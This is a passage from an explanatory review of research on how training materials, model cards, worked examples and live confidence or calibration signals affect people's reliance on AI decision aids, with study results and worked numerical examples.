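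The information doctors want may not improve their diagnoses. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then wrote training material for 20 pathologists. Accuracy figures alone did not help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, because they did not know their own accuracy on the same types of case. Spitzer and colleagues' volunteers had a similar problem. So the team compared the assistant with general pathologists and found that the assistant was particularly good at telling the two mildest grade groups apart.

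They turned this finding into a rule. A pathologist who hesitates between grade groups 1 and 2, and sees that the assistant has chosen 1, should consider the assistant's answer carefully to avoid grading the cancer too severely. The rule starts from the pathologist's own first impression, which she always has. She could not use a table of accuracy by true grade in the same way, because she does not yet know the true grade.

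Pathologists asked how well the software handled crushed tissue, but the team could not answer at first because the data recorded only the cancer grade. Experts had to label the crushed samples before anyone could calculate the software's accuracy on them. The team also warned about mistakes that no pathologist would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, and explained that the software matches visual patterns and has not learned any biology. A few pathologists later said this explanation had made such errors less startling. The StarCraft players in Druce and colleagues' study had refused to believe that the machine could fail in ways no human would, so a sentence or two about how a machine works may be worth including just to make a warning credible.

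### A document or a practice round

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared written information with practice. They recruited 60 people at a university, nearly all keen video-game players, to fly a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second aircraft flown by a software agent. In each of four rounds, which lasted four minutes, the pair had to classify targets as hostile or neutral and identify the hostile targets' weapons. They could classify a target from a safe distance, but had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the participant's.

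Participants could let the agent set its own priorities, tell it which quarter of the map to search and whether to look for weapons, or steer it directly.

One group of 20 first read a six-page model card, a document developers use to describe a machine-learning model. It covered how the agent planned its path and made decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details such as what it could observe. A second group flew a no-stakes practice round with the agent. The control group learned only how to give the agent commands. Everyone then took a three-question quiz about what the agent would do in particular situations.

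| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Model card | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 100 points in the game. The quiz scores were also low. If every question had two possible answers, as the published example does, people who guessed would average 1.5. One question was whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. It would not, because its formula required a lead of at least seven, but only 45% of those who had read the card got this right.

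The preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did, which made sense because the agent's aircraft was tougher. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, and the control group moved towards the same tactic later. Preparation therefore helped people learn sooner what they could also learn from experience, an advantage that matters most when the first mission is a real one.

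Readers of the card adopted this tactic fastest, although eight of them reported needing a round or two before they could use the information. Many then took the tactic too far and left all the dangerous work to the agent. They typically scored about 1,300 points, of which 600 were for identifying every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. A team could earn up to 1,260 more by finishing early, but only after identifying every weapon. The agent could not do that alone in the time, so the participant had to take some of the risk herself.

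Bowers and colleagues regard this as excess caution because it kept many readers of the card from reaching high scores. But many of those who took the risk lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, and the average scores were about the same. Card readers' scores were more consistent, although the difference in spread could be due to chance (p = 0.18). A commander who could not risk losing a crewed aircraft might prefer the way the card readers played.

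The practice group were more willing to experiment. They used the automatic mode more in the early rounds, and eight of them called it effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in those groups said they had hesitated to use it because they did not understand it and did not want to try it out when points were at stake. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration. They tended to describe what the agent did, but understood less about the rules behind its behavior.

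### What people valued about the agent

In interviews after the game, 23 participants told Bowers and colleagues that they valued understanding how the agent made decisions, especially how it planned its path and chose targets. This let them anticipate where it would go and use commands to fit its movements to their own plan. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses because this helped them divide the work. Most found the two exact formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during play.

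In this experiment, the first group provides the better evidence for internal explanations. Like Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft players, these participants had to fit their own moves to the agent's, and a rough account of how the agent chose its moves was enough for that. Someone with four minutes to search a map can use "It flies to the nearest target of the kind you asked for", but not a formula for weighing the agent's health against the number of nearby enemies.

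Of the 23 people who valued knowledge of the agent's decisions, 16 had not read the card and had learned this by watching or practising. Nine of the 13 who mentioned strengths and weaknesses had read it. This is probably because anyone can see where an aircraft flies, but it takes several rounds to notice that it survives damage better. If so, a document should concentrate on facts that are hard to observe. The counts are only a rough guide because the interviewers asked people who had read the card about it and asked the others what they had observed. The card also contained both kinds of knowledge, so the experiment cannot show which kind changed people's tactics.

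### Short statements about types of case

A behaviour description covers only one kind of case, so it is much shorter than a model card. For example, it might state that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* recommends that these descriptions be simple, help a person decide what to do, and cover only failures that are common or serious. Limiting which failures they cover matters because people start to ignore warnings they see all the time.

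In the study, 225 online participants each labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorting satellite images, or identifying birds. One group worked alone, a second saw answers from a simulated AI, and a third saw those answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak category and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak categories were short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker that are easily confused.

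In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. On satellite images the two groups did not differ, probably because people already got about 90% right without help. Adding descriptions to the AI's answers did not significantly change overall accuracy in any task, but with 25 people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

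The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed this harm. Participants could tell the two species apart by sight once they knew to check.

On the reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy in either weak category, although people could have used them without any skill in spotting fakes. There were only two possible answers, as in the Mars landing task, so participants could simply have reversed the AI's answer in both weak categories. A participant who did that and accepted the AI's answer otherwise would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. The group with descriptions scored below 73%, the score for always accepting the AI's answer. Giving people an accuracy figure evidently did not lead them to the best action, and an explicit instruction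 might have worked better.

Most of the gain on reviews came from the ordinary items, where people with descriptions used the AI's good advice more. The study suggests that a warning on some items makes people more willing to trust the AI on items without one. That would be useful if the warnings covered every failure, but dangerous if an unlisted failure occurred. The descriptions had no significant effect on ratings of trust or helpfulness.

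These participants saw each description next to the item it applied to. An operator who learns the same description a week before her mission has to remember it and recognise when it applies.

### Learning from chosen examples

One way to help people recognise a type of case is to show them examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) builds on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar past cases. In its model, a person compares a new case z with the examples she has learned. Each example i has a lesson, "use the machine" or "don't", and a similarity K(z, i) to the new case. She ignores examples that are too different, adds up the similarities for each lesson, and follows the lesson with the larger total. If no example is similar enough, she relies on her old habits.

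Suppose the drone operator has seen the software fail on a truck in fog and succeed on a tank at dusk. A new picture of a truck in haze has a similarity of 0.9 to the first example and 0.5 to the second. According to the model, she will ignore the software's label.

Mozannar and colleagues used this model to choose the examples. Their program simulates a person who learns in this way. It tests each candidate example on the simulated person, keeps the one that most reduces her errors, and repeats the process to choose the next. Online workers answered the chosen questions, which were about written passages, and found out whether they and the machine had been right. They then looked at features of similar questions and wrote themselves a lesson. About half of the workers correctly worked out where the machine failed and performed better afterwards, while the other half drew the wrong lesson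 from the same examples.

### Finding, describing and teaching regions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a five-step method that describes the pattern in words, so that people don't have to find it themselves.

1. People do the task alone and then with the machine's help. The researchers record their answers and when they use the machine's.
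2. A program converts each case into a long list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers.
3. A second program looks for regions, or groups of neighbouring cases, in which people would get more right if they changed their habits. Each region gets a single lesson: use the machine's answer or ignore it.
4. A language model describes each region in words.
5. New participants learn one region per lesson.

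In the third step, a case with numbers x belongs to a region if

√Σ (w × (x − c))² < r

where c is the centre of the region, r is its radius, and the weights w set how much each number counts. The value of a region is the number of errors that people make in it now, minus the number they would make if they followed the lesson. Suppose people accept the software's label on 100 foggy pictures and get 80 wrong, but would get only 45 wrong by their own judgement. The region is then worth 35 correct answers. The program rejects regions that are too small, too large or too mixed to have one clear lesson.

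The program looks for regions where people misjudge whether to rely on the machine, which may differ from the regions where the machine makes the most errors. If people already ignore the machine in fog, a lesson about fog won't improve their decisions, however badly the machine does there. The program can also find regions where people ignore the machine even though it is usually right.

In the fourth step, the language model receives descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and writes a summary. The program then finds an outside case that fits the summary well and an inside case that fits it badly, and prompts the model for a better version. In one example, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first summary didn't mention that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. After the program added a busy city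 street at night as a counterexample and repeated the process once more, the summary specified an uncongested highway.

In each lesson, the participant answers an example and learns whether she and the machine were right. She then sees the description of the region, the recommendation, both accuracy rates and more pictures from the region. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model. Some participants also saw live recommendations, which repeated the relevant rule beside each case.

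| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Together, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Together, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042) and cut decision time from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds per picture. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but without descriptions of regions, reached 80.4% accuracy. This was not significantly better than having no lessons, but it was only 2.2 points below the full lessons, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much the written rules contributed.

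Adding live recommendations to the lessons did not make people more accurate, though they pressed the button to use the machine's answer on 66.5% of pictures, against 25.5% after lessons alone. On exam questions, people who got only the recommendations scored about five points lower and took six seconds longer per question than people who got no help of this kind. After correction for the number of comparisons, the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

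Everyone in these experiments, including those without lessons, first saw a one-page card with the machine's inputs, training data and accuracy. For traffic lights, the card listed the machine's accuracy as 90% on pictures with more than five lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. Participants could not tell which figure applied, because they were still trying to find out whether the picture had any lights. They could use another entry, 83% for pictures without cars. A performance record helps operators only if it divides cases by something they can see before they decide.

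### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons made no difference on exam questions because the machine's one-sentence explanations often indicated uncertainty and the machine was 20 points better than people alone. Learning that the machine is weak in a subject does not help a participant who is even weaker in it.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure in more detail. They first checked whether there was anything to teach, using two measures for each type of question. Coverage is the share of all the machine's errors that fall within the type. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the type divided by the number of right ones.

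In 100 cases of the drone example, the software makes 16 errors in fog and four in clear weather. Fog has a coverage of 80% (16 of the 20 errors) and an error ratio of 4 (16 errors to 4 correct labels). Clear weather has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of about 0.05 (4 errors to 76 correct labels). One rule about fog would address most of the errors and lose only four correct labels.

Stringham and colleagues counted a type as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the machine is wrong at least one time in three. They point out that the right cutoff depends on the application. With the assembly-line payoffs, for example, accepting is no longer worthwhile when the error ratio exceeds 4/16, or 0.25.

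By their standard, there were patterns to teach. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, all the mathematics subjects in the exam met the standard. In a collection of school mathematics problems, five types of problem met it, accounting for 38% of the model's errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, only one type met it, accounting for 11%. Users of the stronger model therefore have fewer patterns to learn, but those patterns cover a smaller share of its errors.

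The method for finding and describing regions worked less well. Stringham and colleagues rated how well its descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). On the exam subjects, the descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1. The researchers usually got better matches by simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what those answers had in common.

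They also questioned using exam scores to measure success. Before and after learning the 2023 descriptions, 20 people in their own study said whether they would use the machine on each exam question, without having to answer it. Eighteen became better at predicting when the machine would fail, and the average effect was large (d = 0.88, where 0.8 counts as large). So people could learn something about the error boundary from lessons that had not raised their exam scores.

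The study had no control group that answered twice without lessons, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The effects also varied greatly by topic. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think that people applied descriptions where they did not really fit. Any rule in words carries this risk, since an operator told that a machine is "unreliable in fog" must still decide whether thin mist is fog.

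### A warning that made people less careful

Learning about a machine's errors can also reduce vigilance. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, had 80 online participants decide where to place food and a generator in a city after a storm. Two software agents each suggested a location and supplied a map that combined data on flooding and no-go areas. For half the participants, both agents supplied the same map, which was wrong on six of the 12 tasks. For the others, the maps conflicted, and the errors alternated between the agents.

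The researchers told half the people in each condition how the agents' maps could be inconsistent and how this affected what they saw. When the agents agreed, the information made no difference to the quality of decisions, since people had no correct map to turn to. When the agents conflicted, people without this information made better decisions on average (p < 0.01). They consulted more of the data and took longer. The informed participants reported less effort and accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but were no better at accepting the right ones.

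Narayanan and Feigh suspect that the informed participants had an "illusion of understanding", while the others noticed the conflict and became more vigilant. This is plausible, because participants who knew that the two agents process maps differently knew the source of the errors, but not how to tell which map was wrong in a given case.

Narayanan and Feigh are nevertheless optimistic about such instruction, because the informed participants improved by about one percentage point per task during conflict. The others improved by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. But each figure has a standard error of 0.4, so the two rates could well be the same. Twelve tasks are too few to show whether the informed group would have caught up.

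### Speed, memory and practice

A document is the fastest way to convey a fact that people would be slow to notice, such as how tough an aircraft is. Examples take longer, but they show people what a type of case looks like, and they produced the best result on the traffic lights. Practice encourages people to try out a machine's functions, but it takes more effort and gives them little insight into the machine's rules. The side effects depend on the content as well as the method. Readers of the model card became more cautious, while people who learned about the two agents' maps became less cautious.

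Most of these experiments tested people within an hour or so of teaching them, so they provide little evidence about memory. The exception is Cai and colleagues' study, in which the pathologists used the cancer assistant over eight weeks. They received a slide deck at the start and a short summary every week. Even with the weekly summaries, eight of the 17 who gave feedback afterwards did not mention the rule about grade groups 1 and 2. The other nine did, and several called it the most useful part of the training.

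With the assistant, the pathologists who recalled the rule graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the rest (p = 0.003). Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group gained seven points from the assistant and the second gained three. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who remember a rule may also be more attentive. But the groups' similar accuracy without the assistant makes it less likely that those who recalled the rule were simply better pathologists. One participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tools in use, so it may help to repeat the main rule after people have had some practice.

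Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free exploration. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) gives similar advice to researchers who introduce people to unfamiliar systems. In one of its cases, a warm-up that closely resembled the real task led people to use more of the system's features, while those given a scripted demonstration with a generic example kept to familiar commands. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a US Navy robotics course that already includes this kind of practice. In its six modules for users of AI, students operate various AI systems in a simulated environment.

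A practice session can teach an operator only about failures that occur in it. If a condition affects one flight in a hundred, an operator who practises on 20 ordinary flights has an 82% chance of not encountering it. She might start work more confident than before because everything went well. Trainers therefore have to include fog, glare and damaged sensors in the session on purpose.

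## Live signals of confidence and reliability

Even a well-trained drone operator has to notice fog and remember how it affects the software. A live signal removes the need for both steps by estimating how likely the current label is to be right. The most common one is a confidence score, a number the machine attaches to each output, such as "tank, 81%". Like a robot's forecast of its own success, the score is performance information and doesn't explain why the label might be wrong.

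### How a machine produces the score

A neural network that sorts pictures first calculates a raw number for each possible label. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. If the raw numbers for a picture are 3 for tank, 1 for truck, and 0 for both bus and ambulance, the results are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.8. The score for "tank" is therefore 20.1 / 24.8, or 81%.

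The method for measuring confidence depends on the type of machine. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its confidence score is the average of the trees' probabilities. For a language model, developers can use the probabilities of the words in its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

None of these calculations checks whether the answer is correct. Softmax also divides 100% among the labels the network was trained on, so a network trained only on tanks, trucks, buses and ambulances must give a combine harvester one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. An out-of-distribution detector may catch such cases, and engineers can also train the network on unfamiliar pictures so that it learns to give them low scores.

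### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To check this, testers sort outputs with known answers into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. The drone's software might give these results for 100 labels (the figures are invented).

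| Score | Labels | Average score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 85% | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
| 90% to 100% | 50 | 96% | 47 | 94% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 2, or 5.5 percentage points. That average looks small, but the middle bin's error can change the operator's decision. With the assembly-line payoffs, she should accept labels that are right more than 80% of the time. If she takes the scores at face value, she accepts the middle bin and loses an average of 2 cents on each of its labels. Over all 100 labels she earns 80 cents, instead of the 140 she would have earned by accepting only the top bin. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here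 it is 15 points, which is a better warning of the problem.

Engineers can often shrink the gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy without retraining the machine. They fit a curve that converts each stated score into the accuracy observed in tests, so the display might show 70% where it used to show 85%. Nizri and colleagues did this for a program that forecast rain and cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8. The correction depends on the test cases, though. If they all came from clear days, a corrected score of 90% could still be far too high in fog.

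### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

The software in the example is right on 80 of its 100 labels. If it marked every label "80%", its calibration error would be zero, but the operator would learn nothing about which labels to reject. She also needs the score to have discrimination, meaning it is usually higher for right labels than for wrong ones.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If we use only the three bins in the table and count ties as half, the AUC is 0.74. Correcting the scores leaves it at 0.74 because the correction doesn't change their order.

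Conversely, a badly calibrated score can discriminate perfectly, as it would if a machine gave 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses a similar example. A user who took the 99% literally would repeat every mistake the machine made, but one who had worked out the pattern would repeat none. In practice, weak discrimination is harder to fix than bad calibration, because it usually requires changing the machine or its training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some of its datasets, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped too heavily for users to tell the answers apart by score.

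A record of accuracy by condition can be judged on the same scale. If the operator treats clear weather as a score of 95% and fog as a score of 20%, as in the earlier example, the AUC is 0.875. Knowing the weather earns her 2.4 cents a label, compared with 1.4 cents for the corrected confidence score. Both sets of figures are invented, but they show that a live score is not necessarily more informative than knowing the weather.

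*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measured how much it matters to people that an AI's confidence score distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The 110 online participants watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs.

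| AI's accuracy | AUC of its score | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised people's final accuracy by 11 points, although the AI's answers were no better. The least accurate AI, whose score identified its errors almost perfectly, helped people more than three AIs that were right more often. The fourth group could still have done better, since someone who followed the AI whenever it was right and otherwise kept her own answer would have reached about 84%, if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Li and Steyvers point out that discrimination doesn't help a person who is only guessing, because she should accept the AI's answer every time.

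### Pilots and an icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the founding experiment on live confidence. In a flight simulator, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice can cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

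The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups were told how well the aid performed, so the benefit came from getting that information for the present situation instead of as an average.

This result deserves more weight than its small size suggests, because the participants were professional pilots doing a realistic version of their job, and McGuirl and Sarter measured an outcome that matters in itself. But none of the pilots got an explanation of the aid's reasoning, so the study does not show which kind of help works better. Designers have since tried similar displays in cars.

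### Confidence against explanation

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Online workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and a classifier's. The workers were right about 65% of the time and the classifier 75%. The study showed the classifier's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, because people tend to understand frequencies better than probabilities.

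In the first experiment, with 72 workers, those who saw the classifier's confidence score switched to the classifier's answer much more often when the score was above 80%. Those who didn't see the score relied on the classifier about equally, whatever the score was. The pattern held even when workers had to choose whether to hand over the decision without seeing the classifier's answer.

But the confidence score did not make the final answers more accurate. Cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for the workers, who were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence, so they did no better by replacing a doubtful answer with their own. When the score was high, the workers already mostly agreed with the classifier. A live score is more useful to an operator who has another way to find the answer, such as a second sensor.

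Zhang and colleagues also told half of the workers that their classifier ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This described how the machine worked, and the workers could see what it was missing. They relied on the classifier as much as the other workers did. That was sensible, because leaving out marital status had lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 83%, but they could not have known this from the description of its inputs.

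The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of SHAP values for the eight facts. People with the chart relied on the classifier equally at all levels of confidence, like those with no help, although the researchers had thought that seeing no prominent bar in a doubtful case might put people on their guard. People with the chart also switched to the classifier's answers significantly less often than people who saw the score. Their final accuracy was no better either.

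Only nine people saw the chart, and Zhang and colleagues recruited them separately, so this is weak evidence against explanations. The first experiment is much better evidence that a score changes reliance. However, a newer result is consistent with the second experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they often kept their own answers, and did so more often the more confident they were.

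### Accuracy on similar cases

A signal can also come from a machine's record of errors. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built such a signal in *Beyond Predictions* for another income task, in which people judged whether a Californian had earned more than $80,000. The AI, a random forest, was right on 80% of new cases.

To find out where the forest failed, the researchers trained a single decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong about each person. The forest was right on 90% of its training cases, so a tree that always predicted "right" would have been 90% accurate on them. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the data to contain as many errors as correct answers. The finished tree had 517 nodes and was right 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It also learned from the forest's own training cases, where the forest made errors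 only half as often as on new ones.

Each path through the tree describes a set of conditions, such as an age range and a type of job, and ends in a group of similar people. Behzad and colleagues could have used these paths to tell participants which conditions made the forest fail, but they thought this would be too much to take in. They displayed only the forest's accuracy for the group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

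The 272 participants, in five groups of about 50, practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 more. They learned after each case whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 |
| The AI's answer | 0.790 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 0.796 |
| Answer and confidence score | 0.825 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 |

Only the two groups with case-by-case signals did significantly better than people without an AI. They got about 33 of the 40 cases right instead of 31. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have got 32 right.

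The gain is uncertain. The researchers formed the group without an AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and a test across all five groups fell just short of statistical significance. People who saw only the AI's answer are a fairer baseline. Judging from the published spread of scores, the 3.5-point lead over them among people shown the confidence score is borderline significant, and the 2.5-point lead among those shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases could easily be due to chance.

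The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that both signals were rightly low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. For right and wrong signals, the next table compares the odds that people shown signals accepted the AI's answer with the odds for people who saw only the answer.

| Situation | With confidence score | With accuracy on similar cases |
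|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| AI wrong, signal low | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| AI wrong, signal high | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

People followed both signals, whether the signals were helpful or misleading. When the machine was wrong, the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, and neither signal significantly changed how often people accepted wrong answers overall. The improvement came from people accepting more right answers. A signal that was misleading on fewer errors would also have reduced overreliance, so the result depends heavily on the researchers' decision to make the signals misleading on half of the errors.

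By contrast, simply stating that the AI was 80% accurate raised the odds of accepting its answer by about a third whether the answer was right or wrong, although only the rise for right answers was statistically significant. Similar rises are to be expected, because the figure was the same for every case.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy on similar cases helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than the confidence score did. But the two signals did not differ significantly when the AI was wrong, and the group shown the confidence score had the higher mean. Neither signal improved people's ratings of how well they understood the AI. The experiment gives no good reason to prefer one signal to the other. It also does not show whether seeing the conditions in the tree would have helped people do better.

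### Scores that point the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied misleading confidence scores more closely in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, people saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people without help had solved only about 26%.

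The confidence matched the advice on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was mismatched on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Advice with matching confidence raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 for advice with mismatched confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching cases "calibrated", but calibration is a property of many outputs together. Even a perfectly calibrated machine is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% confident. They varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Their result therefore shows the benefit of a score that discriminates well, but it does not show that correcting a machine's percentages would produce the same gain.

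People accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence, and they rejected right advice when it came with low confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the ratio of the odds of rejecting right advice to the odds of accepting it was 0.54 when confidence matched the advice and 6.29 when it did not. Low confidence in right advice often left people with a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected.

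Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles themselves. But the effect is large and consistent with how people followed misleading signals in the income experiment. People also rated advice with high confidence as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while matching made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A manufacturer that relied on customer ratings would therefore have a reason to inflate its confidence scores.

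### The Air Force classifier studies

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their partners have studied a simpler display in a series of experiments. Participants check a classifier's labels on pictures of animals, mostly cats and dogs, and correct the wrong ones under time pressure. A green border means the classifier's confidence is at least 80%, and a yellow border means it is lower.

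*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) compared 130 participants' trust in two classifiers. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory's two types of classifier differ. The ordinary type tends to show high confidence whether its label is right or wrong. The calibrated type is also trained on unfamiliar pictures, and its confidence follows its accuracy more closely. In the laboratory's earlier studies, people using the calibrated type corrected more errors and made decisions faster.

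Meyers and colleagues then analysed what 130 people wrote after using one type of classifier or the other. Each person had checked ten pages of 15 pictures, with 15 seconds and about three errors per page. Compared with the other group, users of the calibrated classifier mentioned several times as often that it was accurate when it was confident, and described it as unreliable about half as often. One of them estimated that green labels were right, and yellow labels wrong, about 95% of the time. People can evidently learn what a two-colour signal means within minutes, without being told how the classifier works.

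Confidence and accuracy can also vary separately. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, had each participant use several classifiers with different combinations of the two. In most comparisons, high confidence with low accuracy led to the least trust, the worst performance and the slowest decisions. This combination harms operators most because the classifier gives no warning of its errors, so they have to check everything.

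Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked whether it matters which errors a classifier flags. Their 130 participants knew that the classifier had been trained only on cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, they had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, five of which had wrong labels, flagged with yellow borders. Half of the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, and the other half saw errors on animals outside the trained categories, such as squirrels.

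| Measure | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the classifier works (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 | 0.039 |
| Errors corrected per round (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.25 | 0.001 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 0.026 |

The people who saw squirrels could tell why the classifier failed and felt they understood it better. The others had to guess at reasons such as bad lighting or an unusual breed. Yet the squirrel group corrected slightly fewer errors. Harris and colleagues suggest this group may have become complacent, but warn that a difference this small could be spurious. The two groups also saw different pictures and had to choose different corrections from the menu, which could explain the difference too.

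Knowing the cause of the errors had little chance to help here, because the yellow border already marked every error. That knowledge would be more useful if the signal were less reliable. For example, someone who knows that the classifier has never learned squirrels can reject the label "cat" on a squirrel even when the border is green.

Even with this nearly ideal signal, the groups did not differ in how they rated the classifier's performance or in how willing they were to rely on it. Some participants noticed that only yellow labels were wrong but still checked every picture, so they lost the time the signal could have saved them.

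### How people read probabilities

An operator may also misread an accurate score. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues use its standard formula for how large a stated probability p feels:

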